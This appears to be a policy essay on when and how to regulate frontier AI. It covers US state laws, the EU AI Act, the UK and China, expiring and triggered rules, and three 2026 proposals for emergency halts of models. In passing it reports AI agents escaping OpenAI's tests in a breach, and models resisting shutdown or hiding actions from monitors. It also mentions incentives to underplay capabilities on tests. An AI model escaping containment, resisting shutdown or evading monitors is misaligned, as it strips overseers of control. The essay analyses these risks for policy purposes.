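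Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, are more worried about bad rules that last. Once a statute passes, companies build their businesses around it, and some people come to benefit from keeping it. One state's mistake can also spread. California's flammability rule for furniture in effect became a national standard and filled homes with flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic. Dickinson and Frazier would prefer legislators to wait, or at least to limit how long their statutes last.

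They think courts should act now, however, because the common law already has good tools for dealing with defective products, carelessness and false statements, and judges can adapt those tools to AI one case at a time. Lawsuits also reveal how a technology fails. These points support letting courts act before legislators, but mainly to award compensation.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds on theoretical grounds that liability after a harm works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But Shavell's point about disasters that no company could pay for still applies.

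Anton Leicht objects in *A Moving Target* (July 2025) that legislators keep writing rules for a technology that has since changed. His main example is the EU's AI Act. Its drafters first focused on finished applications, then hurriedly added rules for general-purpose models, with thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Developers then began improving models by letting them compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold doesn't capture. Leicht thought SB 1047 would have had similar trouble identifying the most capable models.

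He concluded that nobody knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively, but he opposed a ban on state laws. He supported reporting requirements, outside evaluations and whistleblower protections, which would be useful whatever technical approach developers took. He also admitted that officials who wait for accidents or effects on jobs to appear may learn of them too late, so he favored collecting information before writing detailed rules.

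### The case for moving early

Bommasani and colleagues draw the opposite lesson about timing from the internet. They argue that early choices are hard to reverse, so governments should act while legislators are paying attention and developers are still settling their habits. They warn that this opportunity may not last. They say it is uncertain whether the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, but if those people are, missing the opportunity would have extremely serious consequences.

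They also point out that someone usually regulates a technology even when legislators don't write a law for it. Morris was the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and courts have applied old laws to many other new problems. But Bommasani and colleagues see litigation as reactive and piecemeal, and convicting Morris punished one person without making the network any safer.

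Delay can also corrupt the evidence that officials are waiting for. By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, yet the companies paid for public statements emphasising uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI developers of similar deceit, but the tobacco example weakens the assumption that the truth will emerge if officials wait, because companies that profit from doubt can use the time to create more doubt.

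But the internet and tobacco are somewhat convenient examples, because everyone now knows the problems were real. A list of early rules against dangers that never appeared would support the case for waiting. Bommasani and colleagues did not endorse any particular bill, and Leicht also wanted more disclosure.

Salib (2025) made a more practical case in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, an article in Lawfare, an online publication about law and security. He defended New York's RAISE bill against writers who agreed that AI might cause disasters but objected to the bill's vague terms, weak enforcement and unequal burdens on companies. He replied that nearly every law has these faults, and that opponents should compare the bill with what would probably happen without it, which he thought was a worse law or none at all. He also thought that later states would find it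 easier to copy a good statute than to write an incompatible one.

Salib argued that Congress could still override bad state laws if they did multiply. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that Congress wouldn't pass a safety law soon, since the same obstacles can block a bill that overrides the states. Two weeks after he wrote, the Senate voted almost unanimously against freezing state laws, which weakens the possible reply that overriding them is more popular in Washington than regulating AI.

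### Which predictions have come true

Ball was right that governments would not stay indifferent. California, New York and Illinois all passed safety statutes after SB 1047 failed, and the Commerce Department restricted two models by secret letter within days of their release. But he had expected evidence to lead to a well-designed law. More than two years later, Congress still hadn't passed one, and the department's letter was not carefully tailored.

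He was also too confident that companies would control the models they kept private. He was mostly thinking of customers who misuse a model, and a developer can monitor those customers and cut them off. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents escaped from OpenAI's own tests, and no malicious customer was involved.

Salib's forecast that states would copy one another has held up well, since the three statutes have much in common. He also predicted no federal action of any kind on AI safety. He was right about Congress, but a year later the executive branch had restricted Anthropic's models and set up voluntary testing. The RAISE Act that became law was weaker than the bill he defended.

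Events lend some support to Leicht's complaint about moving targets. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, might not cover the breach that apparently prompted it. The state laws' reliance on training compute may cause similar problems, but nobody has yet shown that this reliance has let a dangerous model escape regulation.

It is too early to judge Dickinson and Frazier's main prediction, that statutes passed in haste will outlast their usefulness, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the Illinois audit requirement doesn't start until 2028. Their confidence in courts is also largely untested, because the Character.AI case settled and the suits over frontier development were still pending in mid-November.

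The warning that the chance to act is slipping away is the hardest to check. In 2026, a series of break-ins and an election made legislators more interested in AI safety, so a chance that seems to be slipping away can return. It might still be lost as more businesses come to depend on frontier models.

Events so far have not disproved the central claim that society can safely wait for better evidence. No AI system has caused a disaster of the kind SB 1047 was meant to prevent. But on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, two years without a disaster would lower a 20% estimate of the danger only to about 18%.

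## The EU, the UK and China: standards, postponement and early rules

The EU, the UK and China have timed AI regulation differently. The EU passed a statute first and left much of the technical detail to standards bodies. The UK has promised a law but has not yet introduced one. Chinese agencies issued binding rules without waiting for a general AI law.

### How the EU turns a statute into a technical standard

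The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The law was published in July 2024 and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Many of the law's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control a medical device. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data and make it accurate enough for its purpose, though the law doesn't specify a level of accuracy.

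Harmonised standards are supposed to fill the gap. These are European technical standards, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the EU law it covers. The Commission first sends a request to Europe's standards organisations, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC. Experts from the national standards bodies draft the text, and those bodies then collect comments and vote. Finally, the Commission checks the standard against its request and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which is when the presumption begins. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it complies.

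Companies have a lot of influence over the EU's AI standards because drafting takes years and they can best afford to lend staff to it. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission requested AI standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, over a year before the AI Act became law. They missed the deadline of April 30, 2025. The US workplace-safety agency made existing industry standards binding in 1971, but CEN and CENELEC had to write most of theirs for a new statute, whose text legislators were still changing when the work began. They had little settled practice to draw on. The standards also had to cover fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, and engineers who understand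 physical safety have no special expertise in how much unfairness to tolerate in a hiring tool.

### The postponement

The Commission proposed a delay on November 19, 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The resulting law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

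The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the duties for AI uses such as hiring and policing from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The preamble cites late standards, late guidance, and delays by national governments in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

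The Commission was responsible for some of that lateness. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until May 19. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes one example from the draft, software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The Commission classed it as high-risk because a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Seven weeks later, legislators amended the underlying definition and stated in the new preamble that software meant solely to optimise performance has no "safety function". The gas appliance software may still count as high-risk, since a fault could still be dangerous, but a manufacturer that had planned around the draft would have to check its classification again.

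On October 19, 2026, the Commission announced the first citation of a harmonised standard under the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. On the original timetable, companies would have spent 11 weeks under binding duties without a harmonised standard to follow. The new standard covers only a company's quality-management system, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It tells a company how to organise its compliance work, which is easier to agree on than how accurate or fair an AI system must be.

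Postponement was therefore a reasonable response to the lack of standards, but it also rewarded delay, because companies that lend experts to the drafting committees can gain when the committees are slow. The Commission had originally proposed to start the duties only after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with 2027 and 2028 as the latest start dates. Legislators made those dates fixed instead, so slow drafting alone can no longer delay the law. The Commission can also write its own technical specifications if the standards bodies fail to produce standards.

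The delay will affect some systems for much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system that is already on sale when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

EU legislators moved much faster on abusive sexual images made with AI, where they agreed and almost no one needed a technical standard to recognise the harm. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under an older law, the Digital Services Act, after sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot appeared on the platform. The Omnibus then banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, effective December 2, 2026.

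### A code written with the developers

The high-risk rules mostly concern what people use AI for, but the AI Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models. Since August 2025, all providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

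Here the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice instead of waiting for harmonised standards. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, could comment on the drafts. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after its legal deadline but three weeks before the duties began.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still obey the statute and find its own way to prove that it does. Signers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but they don't get the presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. The Commission therefore has more freedom to decide that following the code wasn't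 enough.

The code is much more detailed than the statute. For example, a developer must say who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking each major risk, and give those people enough money, staff and computing power. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which is much harder to inspect than an organisation chart. In *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published over a year after the code, the European Commission was still working out how to interpret these commitments.

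This history complicates the argument that regulators should wait for the industry to agree. Most leading Western developers formally accepted a common set of safety practices, but did so after legislators had made the underlying duties compulsory. If the EU had waited for them to agree first, it might have ended up with something closer to the voluntary White House accord. But the developers helped shape the code, so their signatures are better evidence that they find it acceptable than that it is strict enough.

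### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and order changes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict a model's availability and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the maximum fine could be hundreds of millions of euros.

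The office has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports it. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help the office learn of problems that developers don't report.

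The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. A provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

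In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. By the end of the month there was no report of a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

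Some campaigners wanted a tougher start. Before enforcement began, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". An open letter described by Uuk later called on EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. It also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

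The Commission has reasons to be careful. It has to build a case that would survive in court, and President Trump had already threatened retaliation over a separate EU fine against Google. The AI Act also may not fully cover the Hugging Face attack, because it mainly applies to models placed on the EU market and the attack involved experimental models in OpenAI's internal tests. The code covers some risks that arise before release, but a company could dispute how much the Act lets the Commission do about them.

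The EU's procedure is slower than an American export order but much easier to scrutinise. The Omnibus sets out this procedure for AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Before finding a violation, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain what it plans to do. The company can ask to see the evidence and can offer binding commitments to end the case. The office must publish its decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel a fine. Anthropic had almost none of these protections when it received the June order.

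### The UK's long wait

Long before ChatGPT, British governments were inclined to wait before regulating AI. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe a 2016 House of Commons report that recommended careful scrutiny of AI, but further study before regulation. By 2022 the government's policy was to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The government told existing regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones, and to prefer guidance to new burdens.

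A white paper in March 2023 kept this approach. It gave regulators five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, but no new powers and initially no legal duty to apply the principles. This can work quite well once someone puts a model to a particular use, such as a diagnostic tool that the medicines regulator can examine. But no British regulator has the specific job of checking how a developer contains hacking agents during a test.

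Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised to fill that gap with binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation. It had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, and its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7, 2026, still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

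Labour won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024, so it could very probably have passed an AI bill if ministers had written one. The UK's inaction is therefore much closer to a decision by elected politicians than inaction in Congress is. A British regulator that tried to impose the missing rules itself would have a weaker claim than an American one to be filling a gap that nobody meant to leave.

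The AI Security Institute, which the UK government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does some of the work a regulator might do. It tests models by agreement with developers, publishes research and advises ministers. It can't force a developer to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release, and it can't fine anyone. A developer that dislikes its findings could stop cooperating, although refusing the government's testers might be embarrassing.

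Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, considered such institutes the main success of the first two years of frontier AI policy. Binding rules impose costs at once, but their benefits come later, if the feared dangers appear. That makes the rules unpopular and gives opponents time to organise. Warnings that don't come true also make officials less willing to believe later ones. An institute attracts much less opposition while it builds expertise, and its advice should be influential once the risks are more concrete. Leicht accepted that this argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

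The UK has followed the first part of this strategy about as well as any country. The break-ins of 2026 were the sort of warning Leicht expected would make regulation easier, but the government had no bill ready. An expert institute makes waiting more useful, but ministers still have to decide when to stop waiting.

### China's early and frequent rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, has issued binding AI rules since 2021, sometimes jointly with other agencies. It relies on older statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. In the American debate, this would count as acting first under existing authority.

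| Rules | Draft published | Took effect | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 1, 2022 | Letting users turn off personalised recommendations; registering influential algorithms |
| "Deep synthesis", or synthetic content | January 2022 | January 10, 2023 | Labelling realistic AI-generated content |
| Generative AI services (interim measures) | April 2023 | August 15, 2023 | Illegal content, training data and security assessments |
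| Human-like interaction services (interim measures) | December 2025 | July 15, 2026 | Telling users that they are talking to AI; protecting them from emotional dependence |

The regulator softened the generative AI rules considerably after public comment. The April 2023 draft made providers responsible for ensuring that their training data was true and accurate, which nobody could do for billions of web pages. The final version required them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. The draft also gave a provider three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, but the final version dropped the deadline. It also exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If agents escaped from a Chinese developer's internal tests, the rules might therefore not apply, although other Chinese laws could.

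The regulator also had to revise its vocabulary quickly. It issued the synthetic-content rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, uses this as an example of how fast AI rules go out of date. The term "deep synthesis" never caught on, and the regulator published draft rules on "generative AI" less than five months later.

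Neuillé thinks the early provisions were inadequate for such a widely used technology. That seems right, but the duty to label synthetic content lasted better than the provisions' name. The 2022 rules remained in force, and Chinese agencies issued more detailed labelling measures in 2025. The early, narrow rule did not stop the regulator from adding a broader one, and the main drawback was that companies had to follow several overlapping texts.

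Rules made quickly can still be disruptive. Shortly before the measures on human-like services took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents with human-like personalities. Some users presumably lost harmless agents along with risky ones.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Revision | Industry influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | More than six years from proposal to the first main duties | Legislators took eight months to postpone them | Strong, because companies supply many of the experts who draft standards |
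| EU rules for general-purpose models | Duties from 2025, enforcement from 2026 | The code is easier to update than the statute | Developers commented on the code and could refuse to sign |
| UK | No binding frontier AI rules by September 2026 | Ministers can change policy without legislation | Developers decide whether to cooperate with testing |
| China | About four months from draft to effect for generative AI | The regulator often adds new measures | Comments can soften a draft, but companies have little power to resist the final text |

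China's approach is the fastest, but its rules deal mainly with illegal content, public opinion and the treatment of users. Of the three, only the EU legally requires developers to assess the risks of loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks. These risks are harder to regulate, which explains some of the difference in speed.

An American agency also can't simply copy China's approach, the quickest, because the two political systems differ too much. The Cyberspace Administration answers to the Communist Party's leadership, and Chinese courts can't strike down an agency's rules. Its interim measures don't have to survive anything like the major questions doctrine or a change of party after an election. An American agency that issued an equally broad rule in four months would probably spend years defending it in court.

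Britain and the EU have some advantages over the United States in passing laws. A British government with a large majority can usually pass its bills, and no president can veto an EU law. European legislators also had less to lose at home, because most of the companies that their frontier rules restrict are American. Members of Congress would be regulating some of their country's most valuable companies, which employ many of their voters and can afford to fight a bill for years.

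## Temporary and conditional measures

An agency or court that isn't sure what the final rule should be can still ask for information, issue a warning, write a rule that expires or one that takes effect only if a stated condition is met, or temporarily halt one model. These measures all leave the final rule open, but they fail in different ways.

### Information duties

An information duty requires developers to tell a regulator what they are doing, without limiting what they do. It helps most when officials have no other results to compare an alarming one with. After a year of reports, they would know which dangerous abilities developers test for and how much the results usually change from one model to the next.

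The burden on companies can be small. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The estimate leaves out the work of preparing the email, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't object to the basic idea when they commented on the proposal.

Some information will reach officials only through employees. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have legally released, without warning, a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An employee who reported such a plan would have no protection under laws that cover only reports of lawbreaking. California's SB 53 goes further, but protects only staff whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks.

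A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and announced the finding a day later, so officials would not have learned of it any sooner under a duty to report within 72 hours. Information duties are therefore more useful for preparing officials for the next incident than for stopping the current one.

### Informal warnings

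In *Agency Threats* (2011), the law professor Tim Wu defended a faster tool, the informal threat. An agency can warn companies in a speech, a letter or a private meeting, and they will often change course to avoid something worse. Wu argued that such threats are most useful when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, because a formal rule might fix the wrong problem. He thought they were much harder to justify in a settled industry.

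A regulator's threat works only while companies believe the agency could act on it, as the history of net neutrality shows. In 2004 the head of the Federal Communications Commission asked broadband companies to respect four internet freedoms, and the next year the commission adopted similar principles in a nonbinding policy statement. In 2008 it tried to discipline Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. Comcast sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the commission had no power to discipline the company for this.

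Nathan Cortez replied to Wu in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014). He worried that an agency that starts with threats may never move on to binding action. His main example was the FDA, which published a draft policy on medical software in the late 1980s, never made it final and withdrew it in 2005. Meanwhile, software became part of many medical devices. Cortez wanted agencies to use threats only briefly before taking binding action, and to deal with uncertainty by giving binding rules an expiry date.

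Frontier AI fits Wu's description of a fast-changing industry, and its few leading developers deal with the government constantly, so they are likely to take a warning seriously. OpenAI did so when officials asked it to limit access to GPT-5.6. But that episode also supports Cortez's view, because other developers couldn't read the standard OpenAI was meeting. A better warning would be public and give a date by which the agency will propose a rule or withdraw the warning.

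### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. It reduces the lasting advantage of whoever acts first, because opponents can block renewal at the same veto points that would protect a permanent rule from repeal. A president who dislikes the rule, for example, can refuse to sign the renewal. The drawback is that good rules can lapse this way as easily as bad ones.

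America's security rules for chemical plants far outlasted their original schedule and then ended too suddenly. In 2006 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security set standards for plants that terrorists might attack, but only for three years, while legislators worked on a fuller law. Congress then kept extending the programme for more than a decade. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, but one senator blocked a quick vote, and the programme expired without Congress having decided that the plants were safe.

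Temporary powers can also become permanent once officials depend on them. The Patriot Act of 2001 set expiry dates for 16 surveillance provisions, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. By then, investigators had come to rely on the powers and could warn that letting them expire would be dangerous.

The transparency and audit duties in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have expired after three years, along with its freeze on the broadest state powers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Having both expire together was sensible because developers who wanted to keep the freeze would have had a reason to support renewing the duties. If only the duties had expired, developers could have shed them and kept the freeze by doing nothing.

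An expiry date is more useful if officials have to publish evidence before it arrives. For a two-year rule on isolating test networks, for example, the agency could report after 18 months how many escapes had occurred. Legislators voting on renewal would then know whether the rule had worked.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

A trigger clause keeps a rule from taking effect until something measurable happens, such as a model passing a test of hacking ability. Developers have no new duties unless the danger appears, and officials will already have drafted the rule if it does. It is hard to choose a trigger that people can measure and that will still matter a few years later.

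California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base version had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete. The DeepSeek figure excludes the cost of earlier experiments, so the comparison is slightly unfair, but the gap is very large.

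They would let an agency define which models a law covers, since it can update a definition faster than legislators can. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) roughly follows this advice. It starts with the same $100 million figure but requires the Department of Homeland Security to update the definition every year. The FRONTIER Act follows the advice only partly. Officials could raise its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to exempt models that turned out to be harmless, but they couldn't lower it to cover a model that used less computation and turned out to be dangerous.

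Capabilities are harder to measure than spending. A law that took effect when models could complete 24-hour tasks would have been unusable in spring 2026, because METR couldn't reliably measure how models performed on tasks that long. A developer close to the threshold would also have a reason to choose a test that made its model look less capable, or to put less effort into finding out what the model can do.

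If dangerous models are rare, even a fairly good test can flag more harmless models than dangerous ones. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 new models have some dangerous ability, and that a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 45 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, so only about a third of the flagged models are dangerous. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous rises to 81% if a second, independent test of the same quality also flags it, and falls back to 5% if the second test clears it. A trigger should therefore usually start a short delay and a second test, not a ban, though a second test with the same flaw as the first would add little.

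Legislators could write a rule that takes effect when AI causes actual harm, rather than when a model reaches a certain capability. Harm is often easier to verify, but somebody has to get hurt before the rule applies.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work on AI law, combine several of these tools in a strategy that they call radical optionality. Governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. The argument has four premises:

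1. AI might change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity to provide that oversight.

The fourth premise makes their view different from simply waiting, because the option to regulate later is worth little if no official will be able to use it competently.

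They propose reporting and transparency duties, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security for model weights, and higher pay and faster hiring for experts. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency. They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. But this argument would justify almost any AI programme, since almost any might have a 5% chance of helping. Even with unlimited money, a government would find few skilled model testers, and hiring many of them would take them from developers and independent evaluators.

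One objection is that officials with new tools will look for excuses to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their proposals produce information and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. Others may object that flexible agencies are less democratic than legislatures. Winter and Bullock accept that there is a conflict, but think an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic and undemocratic steps in a crisis. They also argue against leaving safety to private bodies, because a group of companies can't force a reckless competitor to follow its standards.

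The remaining objection is that governments may abuse their new powers. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their recommendations, even though a model escaping human control is the kind of crisis that calls for quick executive action. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish an American company. Their essay came out in April 2026, less than two months before the June export order, which the Institute for Law & AI called a de facto licensing regime.

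Their strategy doesn't settle when a government should stop preparing and start regulating. When Bullock (2026) published a shorter version in July, one reader commented that deciding this was the harder problem. Another noted that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president, which could make it harder for the commission to build an expert staff.

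### Three proposals for stopping a model

Three federal proposals from 2026 deal with the emergency powers that Winter and Bullock left out. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, the same day the second proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced. Anthropic wrote the third and privately showed it to members of Congress in October. Anthropic has a stake in the bill because it would regulate the company and its competitors, and because the June order had shut down Anthropic's two best models for 18 days. The company had not published the draft, so this section relies on descriptions of it in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

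| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a halt | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Required finding | A listed type of incident has occurred outside structured testing | A model presents an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control |
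| Court review | A federal appeals court, if the company petitions within 60 days | None for a provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional claims; a federal court in Washington can then review both | Before any halt |
| Time limit | None stated | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding | Not reported |
| Largest penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation | Not reported |

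The Kill Switch Act has the lowest threshold for harm. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill doesn't require officials to find that a catastrophe is likely. Officials could act if a model had interfered with an instruction to shut down or hidden its actions from a monitoring system. The response would have to be proportionate and could be as mild as suspending one user's account.

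The bill's weakness is that it provides little review after an order is issued. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and if the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The order would stay in force throughout, and officials would never have to justify it again unless the company went to court.

The bill would also do little about a model that nobody outside the company can use, because it covers only companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Its exclusion of structured testing looks strange in hindsight, given that the year's largest incident, the Hugging Face breach, started in a test. The sponsors apparently drafted the bill before they could have known this, since the copy on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

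The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use as well as release. The U.S. House of Representatives text would require the Commerce Secretary to state the basis for an order, any fix that would remove the danger, and what would end the order. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to let the company respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A company that asked for a hearing within ten days would see the evidence, and the Secretary would have to prove the case and decide within 30 days.

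But the hearing would take place inside the Commerce Department, and the Secretary could let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one. A court could then review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. An order as short as the one in June could therefore begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. The Secretary could issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts.

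Final orders have a different weakness, because the bill doesn't limit how often the Secretary can renew them. Requiring a new finding every 90 days is a useful check only if officials take it seriously. National emergencies in the United States lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents kept renewing the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

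The FRONTIER Act would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June order, which rested on the danger that foreign military intelligence would get access to the models. Officials could get around the bar by giving a different reason.

Anthropic's draft would apparently close that gap by forbidding any other part of the government to suspend a model. It would also require the Commerce Department to convince a judge before it could stop anything. This would protect Anthropic and its competitors well against favouritism and retaliation, but it would delay action while the judge learns enough to decide. The draft's list of dangers is also shorter. The FRONTIER Act covers help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published accounts of Anthropic's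 draft mention only biological ones.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates thought the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic had promised to revise it. Bullock, though, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The advocates' criticism is fair if a model is already doing damage, since even a quick hearing takes time. It is less convincing when the danger is disputed and the model isn't yet on sale, because the developer can wait a few days while a judge reads the evidence.

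None of the three proposals clearly combines a fast order with fast court review. A statute could let the Commerce Secretary halt a model for, say, five days, and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

### One disputed model

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. Government testers, working with the developer's permission, find that it takes over a simulated power company's network in 3 of 20 attempts. The developer objects that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and that an older model already on sale succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts.

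An agency could start by publishing the result and asking the developer to hold the model back until the testers have repeated their work. The developer might well agree, because refusing would look terrible if an attack followed. But other developers wouldn't know whether 3 out of 20 was now the limit, and the agency might have no power to stop the developer from releasing the model anyway.

A trigger would provide the missing limit. A statute could, for example, forbid the release of any model that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts until its developer fixes the problem. This model's 15% success rate is above that threshold, but it comes from only 20 attempts, and a model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would succeed three or more times in 20 about a third of the time. The statute would also have to state whether testers should leave the safeguards on. A developer could reasonably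 want them on because customers will use the model that way, while testers could reply that hackers often find ways around safeguards.

More testing could settle much of the dispute, so the agency might ask a judge to halt the public release for 14 days. The judge would only have to decide whether the dispute is serious and whether two weeks of testing could resolve it, not whether the model is dangerous. Meanwhile, the developer could keep working on the model and letting vetted customers use it. If the testers recorded 30 successes in 200 attempts, the limit would almost certainly apply, because a model with a true rate of 10% would succeed that often only about 2% of the time. If they recorded 12, the order would expire and the company could release the model.

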